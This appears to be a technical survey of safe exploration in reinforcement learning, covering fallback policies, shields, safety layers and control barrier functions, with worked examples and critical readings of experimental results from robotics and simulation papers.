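Suppose the budget is 25 and a robot has already incurred a cost of 12 when its exploring policy proposes a shortcut. The model predicts that taking the shortcut and then following the baseline will add 6, and the margin for uncertainty is 9. The total is 27, so the baseline takes over. In a later episode, more data may have reduced the margin to 4. The total is then 22, and the robot can take the shortcut. Unlike this example, the actual algorithm discounts later costs. The safety proof relies on every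 permitted action leaving enough of the budget for the baseline to finish the episode. With high probability, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode.

The agent improves its exploring policy inside the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated episode ends when the baseline would take over in reality, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the baseline whenever it can safely earn more. Ending episodes this way also turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard reinforcement learning can solve. In an experiment where simulated episodes continued past the switch, the agent had no signal that it was relying on the baseline, and it kept incurring high costs.

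The agent maximises a single objective inside the model:

E[Σ (r̃ + βσ)]

Here r̃ is the task reward, including the final reward at a switch. The weight β is the sum of two parts, one for learning how to earn more reward and one for enlarging the set of policies that pass the safety test, and the proof gives a formula for each. In a cart-pole experiment, the agent explored too little to expand its safe set when β was small, and explored too much and lost reward when β was large.

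The paper also bounds cumulative regret, which is all the reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. Up to constants, the bound is

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. If Γ grows slowly, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But the bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics.

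The researchers compared SOOPER with SAILR (which also falls back on a safe policy), CRPO and a multiplier method on five simulated tasks. They recorded the highest average cost at any point in training, which is a stricter test than checking only the final policy. The agents started with policies trained under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in every task and earned at least as much reward as every other method that did. The comparison did not include ActSafe, so the evidence for SOOPER's advantage over it during exploration comes from the theorems.

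SOOPER also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a baseline policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled the baseline's reward across five repetitions and stayed within the safety limit throughout. A second version started from a baseline trained on about ten minutes of real driving data and also met the limit. But the simulator-trained policy had collected those data, so the car still depended on a policy that was safe enough to drive before learning began.

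The quality of the baseline affects learning as well as safety. In one simulated task, a baseline that only braked the robot kept it within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly than with a baseline that could already reach a larger goal.

### When σ is wrong

For curiosity, it is often enough that σ ranks behaviours correctly from least to best understood, but for caution its size must also be right. If σ is half its correct size everywhere, every policy's total bonus in ActSafe's expansion phase is halved, so their ranking stays the same. The agent still favours unfamiliar behaviour as strongly, but with only half the safety margin. In SOOPER, the bonus competes with task reward, so the same error would also make the agent less curious, and it might collect less of the data that could reveal the error.

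Suppose a route has a predicted cost of 18 and a true cost of 30, with a budget of 25. If σ is 7 and m is 2, the pessimistic cost is 18 + 2 × 7 = 32, so the agent stays away. If σ is underestimated as 3, the pessimistic cost is 18 + 2 × 3 = 24, and the agent can take the route. A designer who suspects that σ is too small everywhere can raise m to 5, which brings the pessimistic cost to 18 + 5 × 3 = 33.

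A larger m doesn't help when all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake about a route. Their predictions agree, so σ is close to zero, and the bonus and the safety margin both nearly disappear, whatever their weights. The agent then has no reason to investigate the route or avoid it, so it will take the route as soon as the task reward favours it. Searching through many policies increases the danger, because policies with underestimated costs are more likely to pass the safety test.

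For Gaussian processes, a proven formula gives how many multiples of σ the error bars must span. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its relatives replaced this formula with a constant, usually 2. In numerical experiments with such a constant, the true function fell well outside the error bars, even in fairly simple settings.

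The proven formula solves this only if the designer knows B, the bound on the function's norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that, for realistic problems, it currently seems impossible to derive B from reasonable prior knowledge. Setting B too low can easily lead to safety violations, while setting it too high can make the error bars so wide that the safe set stops growing.

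*PACSBO* (2024) proposes estimating the norm from data instead, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety guarantees for an algorithm that does so. A function fitted to the data tends to have a smaller norm than the true function, and underestimating the norm can lead the algorithm to treat unsafe actions as safe, so it deliberately overestimates the norm.

Another option is to base the safety test on something other than σ, so that errors in σ don't affect it. The LosBO algorithm certifies settings as safe using an upper bound on measurement noise and a Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the function can change (1 in the drone example). However, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* argues that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

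### How far the safe set can grow

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask how large a region an agent can ever reach by exploring safely. They require the agent to stay within a safety limit at every step, and their model lists every possible next state for each state and action. A region is safe if none of the listed outcomes breaks the limit or leaves the region.

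Yang and colleagues' method repeatedly finds the largest safe region under the current model, gathers data throughout that region, and deletes every prediction that the data or the Lipschitz constant rules out. With fewer predictions left, a larger region may be safe. Eventually neither the region nor the model changes, a state they call an equilibrium. More curiosity can't help beyond this point without further assumptions about the world. They also prove that some assumption of continuity is necessary, because the agent has to learn about the outside of the region from data collected inside it.

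An overestimated Lipschitz constant can stop this process almost immediately. In a simulated task of controlling an object's position and speed, the true constant was 1.73:

| Assumed constant | Rounds until growth stopped | Share of the largest possible safe region found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 16% reduced the result from the whole region to about 1% of it. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it gradually, without going below the true constant. But when the region stops growing, it's hard to tell whether the estimate is still too high or the region has reached a real limit. In a pendulum task, the method found only 52% of the largest possible region. Yang and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium itself may have been smaller than that region, or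 that their approximate calculation may have missed part of the equilibrium.

None of these runs broke the safety limit. Yang and colleagues add that an agent can remain safe even if the real outcome falls outside its model's predictions, as long as the worst predicted outcome is at least as dangerous.

Computation also limits growth, because the time needed to update a Gaussian process increases with the cube of the number of observations. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with an average of nearby measurements. The agent moves on a finite grid and knows where its actions lead, but not which cells are safe. It keeps running totals for each cell and updates only those near the latest measurement, so an update takes the same time however much data it has. The error bars include a term that doesn't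 shrink with more data, equal to the Lipschitz constant multiplied by the averaging distance.

Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm on terrain data from Mars, where cells with slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for a Gaussian process method that always set its error bars at 4.1 times its uncertainty estimate. The new algorithm had no safety violations, and the Gaussian process method had one. They also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 safe states and the Gaussian process method 674, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure can't be a simple count of safe cells. The Gaussian process method also had a rule that stopped expansion early. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands its safe set more conservatively and needs more iterations, so a real rover using it would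 save computing time but have to take more measurements.

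## How does a shield limit what a curious agent may try?

A shield checks each action just before the agent carries it out, whereas most of the methods so far evaluate a whole policy by its expected cost. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the technique to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield needs a safety rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. It works with any learning algorithm because it depends only on the agent's inputs and outputs. They say the main drawback is the need for a model, since someone must already know, at least roughly, which actions are unsafe in which situations.

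### Computing a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. With h steps to go, the risk is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′, h − 1)

where P is the probability of each next state s′ and m is the lowest risk that any behaviour can achieve from there. In an unsafe state m is 1, and in any other state with no steps left it is 0. A program starts from these values and works backwards until it has the risk of every action in every state. The shield then allows every action whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action passes, it falls back on the least risky ones.

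Suppose a robot is on a landing at the top of some stairs. The middle of the landing is safe. At the edge, each step along the stairs has a 10% chance of causing a fall, and steering back to the middle has a 2% chance. Steering back is the safest behaviour, so m is 0.02 at the edge.

| Action | Risk |
|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 0 |
| Drive from the middle to the edge | 0.02 |
| Steer from the edge back to the middle | 0.02 |
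| Continue along the edge | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118 |

With a threshold of 5%, the robot may drive to the edge but must then turn back. With a threshold of 1%, it can't go there at all. If it started the episode at the edge, no action would meet that threshold, and the fallback would allow it only to steer back.

The risk also depends on the horizon h. With h = 1, driving to the edge has a risk of zero, because the robot can't fall until its second step. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested different horizons in a task where the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one, each 100 steps long. With horizons of 75 steps or fewer, the final policies took the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

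A shield that looks further ahead needs more computation. In a two-player game of Snake, the shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) computed risks while the agent's snake was travelling to its next junction. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps and averaged more than 10 seconds for horizons close to 30.

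Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that it applies to each decision separately, so repeated small risks can add up. The 5% threshold lets the robot on the landing visit the edge any number of times at a 2% risk per visit. After 35 visits, it is more likely than not to have fallen. A bonus for each unfamiliar spot along the edge gives a curious agent a reason to make all those visits.

### Masking and replacement

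*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) presents two main ways to connect a shield to an agent. Masking, or pre-shielding, gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. Replacement, or post-shielding, lets the agent choose freely and swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that corrects an action only if it would break the safety rule.

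Masking requires a learning algorithm that can restrict its choice of actions at every step. Replacement works with any algorithm, but the designer has to choose the substitute action. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the safest available action, or the safe action that the agent values most. They warn that replacement can bias what the agent learns, because it observes the outcome of an action it didn't choose.

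Pranger and Könighofer tested masking in a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Shielded agents had few accidents and earned high reward early in training. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. The software generated the shield's model directly from the environment's definition, so the two matched exactly, which is not guaranteed for a real robot.

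### What happens to the bonus on a blocked action

Suppose the robot is now facing the stairs and can propose to go left, right or forward. The shield always blocks the forward action and makes the robot brake instead. The agent proposes whichever action has the largest bonus, b = 1/√N, and an untried action has a bonus of 1.

If N counts only executed actions, the bonuses for left and right fall below 1 after two tries each, while the bonus for forward stays at 1. The agent therefore proposes forward at least 96 times in 100 visits to this spot. The robot is safe, but it brakes on nearly all those visits and learns almost nothing.

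One remedy is to count blocked proposals as tries. The agent then divides its proposals about equally among the three actions, and after 100 visits all three bonuses are about 0.17. But blocked proposals need a separate count. If the agent also records them as ordinary experience, its model of the world will learn that driving forward leaves the robot where it is, which is true only while the shield is on.

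Masking prevents the wasted proposals, but the bonus can still draw the agent toward blocked actions. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from the best action there. If that estimate includes blocked actions, the top of the stairs keeps the full value of an untried action, and the agent travels there to take an action that the shield will block. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a bonus of 1 still adds 0.35 to the value of a state ten steps away. The designer has to apply the mask to these estimates as well as to the agent's choices.

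A third remedy is to give the agent a penalty for each blocked action, large enough to outweigh the bonus.

| Treatment of forward | Blocked proposals in 100 visits | Bonus for forward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Count only executed actions | At least 96 | 1 |
| Count blocked proposals too | About 33 | 0.17 |
| Mask it | 0 | 1, but unavailable |
| Penalise it heavily when proposed | 1 | 1, outweighed by the penalty |

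The best choice depends on whether the shield will change. If the model is fixed and correct, the agent loses nothing by giving up on forward. If the shield may later classify forward as safe, masking has an advantage because it leaves the bonus intact, so the agent will try the action as soon as the shield allows it. An agent that has learned a large penalty may keep avoiding the action.

Surprise bonuses behave differently because the agent can calculate them only after seeing an outcome. When the shield blocks an action, the agent never sees what that action would have done, so it gets no bonus for that outcome. If the shield replaces "forward" with "brake" and the agent credits the result to "forward", the bonus for "forward" fades as the result of braking becomes predictable.

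### Teaching the agent what the shield blocks

Könighofer and colleagues used Snake to test whether an agent trained behind a shield learns to act safely on its own. Their agents had no exploration bonus. A plain shield gives an agent little opportunity to learn this, because it prevents the crashes that would earn a negative reward. Their "informed" shield therefore penalized the agent with a reward of −100 for every action the shield blocked, whether or not the agent had chosen it.

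One agent was trained to play aggressively by cutting off its opponent, which meant taking risks. A strict shield blocked any action with a collision risk above 1%, and a lenient one blocked any above 50%. After 270,000 training steps, each version played 1,000 games with the strict shield and 1,000 without.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
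| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty | 741 | 925 |

In games without a shield, the agent trained under the strict shield won 698 times. Adding the penalty raised this to 776, still well below the 870 wins of the agent trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was hard to learn from because it applied to actions that might cause a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent is penalized at the collision itself. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

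With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well, and none lost through a collision. The penalty is therefore a weak substitute for a shield, but it did not appear to hurt shielded agents in this experiment.

### When the agent can't see where it is

The shields above need to know the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement with a shield that tracks every state the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if there is a safe way to continue from every set of possible states that could follow.

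If a robot knows only that it is in one of two corridors, and one of them has stairs on the left, the shield stops it from moving left in both. The robot can regain that option with an observation that rules out the corridor with the stairs. In one of the tasks, the agent could scan the whole grid for this purpose. An agent can therefore gain more allowed actions by gathering information, without trying anything risky.

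This shield needs only a list of which states can follow which, not their probabilities, because it permits no chance of reaching an unsafe state. A shield that only has to avoid unsafe states remains valid if the list includes some impossible transitions, although it may be too strict. The safety guarantee no longer holds if a real transition is missing.

Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes in each of six tasks. On average, unshielded agents violated the safety rule in 3,153 of those episodes, and shielded agents never did. The researchers also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. Removing it suddenly led to 1,867 violations during training, while gradually lowering the probability of applying it led to 27. Gradual removal worked much better here than removal did in Snake, although the tasks and algorithms also differed.

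The shield also made useful experience more common. In a maze with traps, an unshielded agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. But a shield does not lead the agent towards a goal. When the agent had to escape from a faster robot, acting at random got it to the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, so an exploration bonus could still help.

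### Learning the shield's model during training

A designer may know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The adaptive shielding method of Brorholt and colleagues starts with a list of possible outcomes. It estimates their probabilities, with error bars, from the agent's experience and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

Because risk estimates have error bars, a shield can be robust or optimistic. If the data put the risk of a manoeuvre between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the manoeuvre, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it.

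Either choice can turn out badly. If the true risk is 15%, the manoeuvre is acceptable, but by Hoeffding's inequality it would take about 738 tries to bring the upper bound down to 20%, and the robust shield allows none. If the true risk is 28%, the optimistic shield allows about 288 tries before the lower bound reaches 20%, and about 81 of them end in an accident.

Brorholt and colleagues mostly used robust shields and found that these could stop exploration. A robust shield treats a rarely tried action much like one that data have shown to be dangerous. After finding one acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions. In two of the five test environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

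Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones. This provides the missing data but gives up the safety limit during training. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent has a 99.4% chance of ignoring the shield at least once. They suggest that future versions could favour little-tried states and actions in these steps. That would collect data faster, but it would direct the unprotected steps to where the shield is based on the least data.

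The first shield also offers limited protection. It has no data, so nearly every action looks too risky, and the shield falls back on allowing any action whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. When all actions look equally risky, this rule allows all of them.

The tests covered five small simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. The risk threshold was 5%. The final policies from the standard robust shield had these rates of unsafe episodes:

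| Environment | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two roads | 0% |
| Crossing ground with sinkholes | 3.6% |
| Visiting checkpoints near a gravity well | About 4% |
| Walking around a predator | About 4.5% |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 8.3% |

Without a shield, 40.1% of the agent's episodes were unsafe in the road task and 99.2% were unsafe near the gravity well, even though it received a penalty for every violation. With an "oracle" shield, which used the true probabilities, the rate near the gravity well was 4.5%. The learned shield was about as safe there, but its agent earned less than half as much reward, 8.27 compared with 19.86. During training, the two shields led to similar numbers of violations in most environments.

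The aircraft task shows how a robust shield can make a policy less safe. The agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed the error bars along that route. Other routes still had wide error bars and high worst-case risks, so the shield kept the agent on the route it knew, even if a safer one existed. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes under the final policies from 7.0% to 12.9%. This is probably because frequent updates commit the agent to a route before it has tried many others.

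### Collecting the data first

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by building the shield before the agent starts training. They use a simulator to sample the results of every action in every state, and put an interval around the probability of each result. They then design the shield for the worst combination of probabilities within those intervals.

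Their shield also limits how much risk can add up across decisions, which a threshold on each decision does not. It caps the total risk for an episode and tracks how much is left. If the cap for the robot on the landing is 5%, its first visit to the edge leaves about 3% and its second about 1%. A third visit would use 2%, so the shield allows it with a probability of 54%. The chance of a fall during the episode is then exactly 5%, however large the bonus for visiting the edge.

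Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the total risk within the limit during and after training. They set the confidence that all the intervals are right at 95%. They also prove that the shield allows a policy close to the best safe one if the intervals are narrow enough and some technical conditions hold.

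The experiments used two versions of each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. With too few samples, the intervals could be so wide that no policy met the limit in the worst case, so no shield could exist. When there were enough samples to build robust shields, they met the limit, and reward rose with more data. Shields that used the average observed probabilities, without intervals, often allowed high reward but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each test used only three training runs and estimated safety from 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements that robust shields meet the limit.

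No amount of sampling can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. The designer must either know all possible outcomes or assume a minimum probability for each. Suppose that minimum is 1% in an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. Even if an action in one state leads to the same place every time, ruling out another outcome takes about 1,420 samples, or about 570,000 for all actions in all states. If a floorboard gives way once in 10,000 steps, the assumption is wrong and the shield may miss the danger.

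This method protects a curious agent from its first training episode onward, but only because the risky trials have already taken place in a simulator. The 95% confidence refers to the simulator's probabilities and doesn't account for differences between the simulator and the real robot.

### Falling back on a trusted controller

Robots with continuous positions and speeds have too many states for a table of risks. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead assumes that the designer has a simple backup controller and knows a region in which it can keep the robot safe indefinitely. A Gaussian process learns how the robot moves. Before each action, the shield goes through three steps:

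1. Predict the result of the proposed action, with error bars.
2. Predict what would happen if the backup controller took over for the next N steps, with error bars that take account of the growing uncertainty.
3. Allow the action if the whole predicted range stays safe and ends inside the backup controller's region. Otherwise, let the backup controller act.

SOOPER's fallback policy works similarly but compares an expected cost with a budget. Goodall's shield limits the probability of ever leaving the safe region. The designer sets a tolerance for each step, and the tolerances add up over the episode, so 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps gives a total risk of at most 10%.

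This guarantee requires accurate error bars. Goodall reports temporary violations early in training, before the Gaussian process's error bars became reliable. By the end, the shielded agents had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. A designer who needs safety from the first episode would therefore have to calibrate the model beforehand on data from elsewhere.

As in SOOPER, the agent improves its policy inside the learned model. To encourage exploration, Goodall starts more of the simulated runs from states the agent has rarely visited. If a run becomes unsafe, it ends with no further reward, so the agent gains nothing from novelty beyond that point.

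How much the agent can try in practice depends on the backup controller. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the controller's safe region was so small that the shield intervened at every step, and the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot still stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned the full reward for doing so.

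## How do safety layers and barrier functions correct continuous actions?

A shield can check a short list of actions one by one, but a robot that sets its own speed has infinitely many possible actions. A safety filter instead calculates the action nearest to the policy's output that satisfies a safety condition. If the policy outputs a speed of 3 and the condition allows at most 1, the robot drives at 1.

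### The smallest correction

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added such a filter to a policy network as its last layer, which they call a safety layer. It is meant for physical quantities that change smoothly, such as the temperature in a data centre. Here the safety cost c is the current reading, and it must stay at or below a limit C at every step. A small neural network g takes the state as input and estimates how much c will rise per unit of each component of the action. The predicted next cost is

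c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

The layer has to find the action closest to the proposal a that keeps this prediction within C. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the allowed actions lie on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest way to a flat boundary is at right angles to it, which is the direction of g. Subtracting kg from the action lowers the predicted cost by k(g · g), so the excess disappears when

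k = (c(s) + g · a − C) / (g · g)

The layer executes a − kg, with k set to zero if the proposal is already within the limit.

Suppose the cost is 0.5, the limit is 1, g is (0.3, 0.1) and the policy proposes (2, 1). The predicted next cost is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. Since g · g = 0.1, k is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 and the executed action is (1.4, 0.8), with a predicted cost of exactly 1. As with a budget, a larger β can change the proposed action but not which actions the layer permits.

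Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the safety layer, the agent had no violations in evaluation episodes throughout training, across ten runs per task. Without it, many episodes ended at a wall, even when the agent received a penalty for coming close. In the two spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

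The count of zero violations starts only after the layer has learned g. To collect data for learning g, the agent took random actions for 1,000 episodes per task, and an episode ended whenever the agent crossed a limit. On a real machine, Dalal and colleagues would use existing logs and have a conservative backup controller take over at the limit. Varied data mattered more to the safety layer's performance than low prediction error. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, g became more accurate on average but the safety layer performed worse.

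A curious policy will also visit states that the old data barely cover. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe driving methods, therefore keeps training the linear model alongside the policy. Dalal and colleagues found no benefit from this continued training in their tasks, but their agents had no novelty bonus and stayed in small enclosed spaces that random actions had already covered.

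### When two limits bind at once

The formula for k assumes that at most one limit needs a correction. With several limits, the layer calculates k for each and applies only the largest correction. Suppose a robot approaches a right-angled corner at speed 3 towards one wall and 2 towards the other, with a limit of 1 in each direction. The corrections are 2 and 1. The layer applies only the first, so the robot slows to 1 towards the first wall but still moves at 2 towards the second, which is over the limit.

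Applying both corrections would give the right answer here, (1, 1). But in a corner narrower than a right angle, backing away from one wall moves the robot towards the other, so each correction partly undoes the other. The general solution is to give all the limits to a quadratic program solver, which handles problems with a quadratic objective and linear conditions. Dalal and colleagues also suggest trying every combination of limits if only a few can restrict the action at once, or replacing the separate limits with one limit on the distance to the nearest wall. They report no trouble near corners in their tasks.

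### Slowing down before the wall

A correction at the last moment can come too late for anything with momentum. Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by setting C tighter than the real limit, so that the spaceship began to turn 0.05 units from a wall in a corridor 1 unit wide. A control barrier function makes the slowdown gradual. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe, such as the distance to the nearest wall. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition in two forms. In continuous time, it is

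dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α sets how fast the system may approach danger. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. For a robot that acts in discrete steps, the condition is

h(s′) ≥ q h(s)

with q between 0 and 1. After n steps, h is at least qⁿ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖v − v_proposed‖² subject to h(s′) ≥ q h(s)

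Suppose a robot is at position 0.8 and a wall is at 1, so h = 0.2. A time step lasts 0.1, and h may at most halve per step. The policy proposes a speed of 3, which would take the robot to 1.1, beyond the wall. The condition requires

0.2 − 0.1v ≥ 0.1

so the highest allowed speed is 1. If the policy keeps proposing 3, the robot moves as follows:

| Step | Position | h | Executed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
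| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

The robot keeps approaching the wall but never reaches it. With one limit, the problem has the same closed-form solution as the safety layer, except that the slope comes from the geometry of h instead of a network trained on costs. When an obstacle is curved, the exact discrete condition is no longer linear. Yang and colleagues replace it with the continuous condition and prove that the resulting error per step shrinks faster than the time step.

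The example works because the robot sets its speed directly. If it could only accelerate and brake, h would have to depend on speed as well as distance. A robot at 0.8 that is moving at 3 and can brake at a rate of 10 needs 0.45 units to stop but has only 0.2, so no filter can stop it in time.

### A margin for model error

The condition also relies on the predicted next position being right. If the model may err by up to 0.05 per step, the filter has to subtract that from the predicted h:

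0.2 − 0.1v − 0.05 ≥ 0.1

This lowers the highest allowed speed from 1 to 0.5. Even if the robot then slides 0.05 further than predicted, it ends the step at 0.9 with h = 0.1, as the original rule required.

The margin can come from the epistemic uncertainty σ of a Gaussian process or an ensemble of networks. The table uses 2σ. Its last column gives the position at which the filter would stop any further approach if σ stayed the same.

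| σ | Margin | Highest speed at 0.8 | Approach stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.075 | 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the robot has to back away from the wall, although it would be safe where it is if the model were accurate.

An agent that pursues only task reward soon repeats the same few routes, so σ falls along them and the filter restricts it less. A bonus based on σ sends the agent elsewhere once σ falls. The curious agent therefore spends much of its time where the margin is widest, and the filter slows it most where it has most to learn. It can still learn there, because driving slowly or staying at a distance also produces data. But if σ is too small in some region, the bonus is too low and the margin too narrow, the same problem that affects the pessimistic cost estimates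 discussed earlier.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use uncertainty itself as a barrier. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the environment as an ensemble of networks, then trains a filter inside that model. The filter must keep the agent away from failures and from any state and action where the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Its training also discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary. The agent then collects real data with the filter on, and the algorithm retrains the model, which expands the region of low uncertainty.

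Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on balancing a pole while moving a cart to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods, including a Lagrangian one. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of ten runs. However, these counts exclude any failures that occurred while collecting the recorded data it started with.

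Although the agent had no exploration bonus, the certain region expanded far enough on the cart task to include the distant goal. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, the region expanded less and performance levelled off. Eisele and colleagues suggest adding active exploration of the model. Under this filter, a bonus for σ could draw the agent only as far as the threshold, so it would gather data along the edge of the certain region.

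### When the margin is wider than the safe region

In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measure the margin directly from prediction errors. Their model uses the Koopman method, which adds features to the state so that linear equations can describe complicated motion. They fit the model to 10,000 random steps and test it on another 2,000. They set the margin to the 95th percentile of the test errors in predicting h.

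The table shows the share of steps that broke the safety limit in test episodes at the end of training:

| Task | Margin | No filter | Koopman filter | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% | 20.4% |
| Drone following a path | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Two-legged walker | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% | 3.3% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% | 97.7% |

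The walker and the running robot had a speed limit, so h was the limit minus the current speed. Speed changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and linear equations predict this poorly. This made the margin so wide that the motors often couldn't satisfy the condition. In such cases the filter allows a shortfall, called slack, and the guarantee no longer holds.

On these two tasks, the filter's condition was probably impossible to satisfy once a robot was far over the speed limit. At the walker's lowest h of −7.81, the formula requires the next h to be at least −0.08, which means removing nearly all the excess speed in one step. This explanation also fits the high rates of slack that Kushwaha and Biron report. They instead describe the filter as inactive, saying that every action satisfies the condition at such speeds, but their formula doesn't support this. The policy was also trained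 with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, which probably accounts for some of the reduction in violations. On the running robot, reward fell by 70%.

The count of zero violations for the cart should also be treated with caution. The filtered and unfiltered agents had the same average safety cost, 9.6. The lowest reported h was about 1.94, but a cart within 0.2 of the centre is at most 0.2 from its nearer limit. The filter and the violation count may have used a looser limit than the one stated.

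A margin measured once also works poorly for a curious agent, because its 95% coverage applies only to situations like those in the random test data. Even if that coverage held everywhere, about 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode would have errors larger than the margin. Covering every step of such an episode for two limits with 98% confidence would take about 100,000 test steps. The margin is still useful as an early warning, because a designer can compare it with typical values of h before training starts.

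Kushwaha and Biron warn that early results can be misleading. After 150,000 steps, all their versions of the walker appeared safe because none had yet learned to move fast. The differences emerged later, in the million-step runs.

### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

When the robot at 0.8 proposes a speed of 3 and drives at 1, the learning algorithm must credit the result to one of the two speeds. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two options in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the algorithm credits the proposed action. If the filter counts as part of the policy, the algorithm credits the executed action and calculates how each change to the policy would affect that action after filtering.

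Either way, the filter turns different proposals into the same action. Proposed speeds of 1.5, 3 and 10 all become 1 and lead to the same next state and reward, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose the best speed is 0.6. A critic, the network that predicts the return from each action, will learn that every speed above 1 is equally good if it is trained on proposed actions. Its slope there is zero, so a policy that proposes 3 gets no signal to slow down. A critic trained on executed actions can learn that 0.6 is better than 1. But lowering the proposal from 3 to 2.9 still leaves the filter's output at 1, so the calculated effect of that change is also zero.

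When one limit binds, the policy loses only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the limit, so it can still learn to move along the limit. Where several limits meet, the policy loses the gradient in more directions, and at a corner of a two-dimensional action space it can lose the whole gradient.

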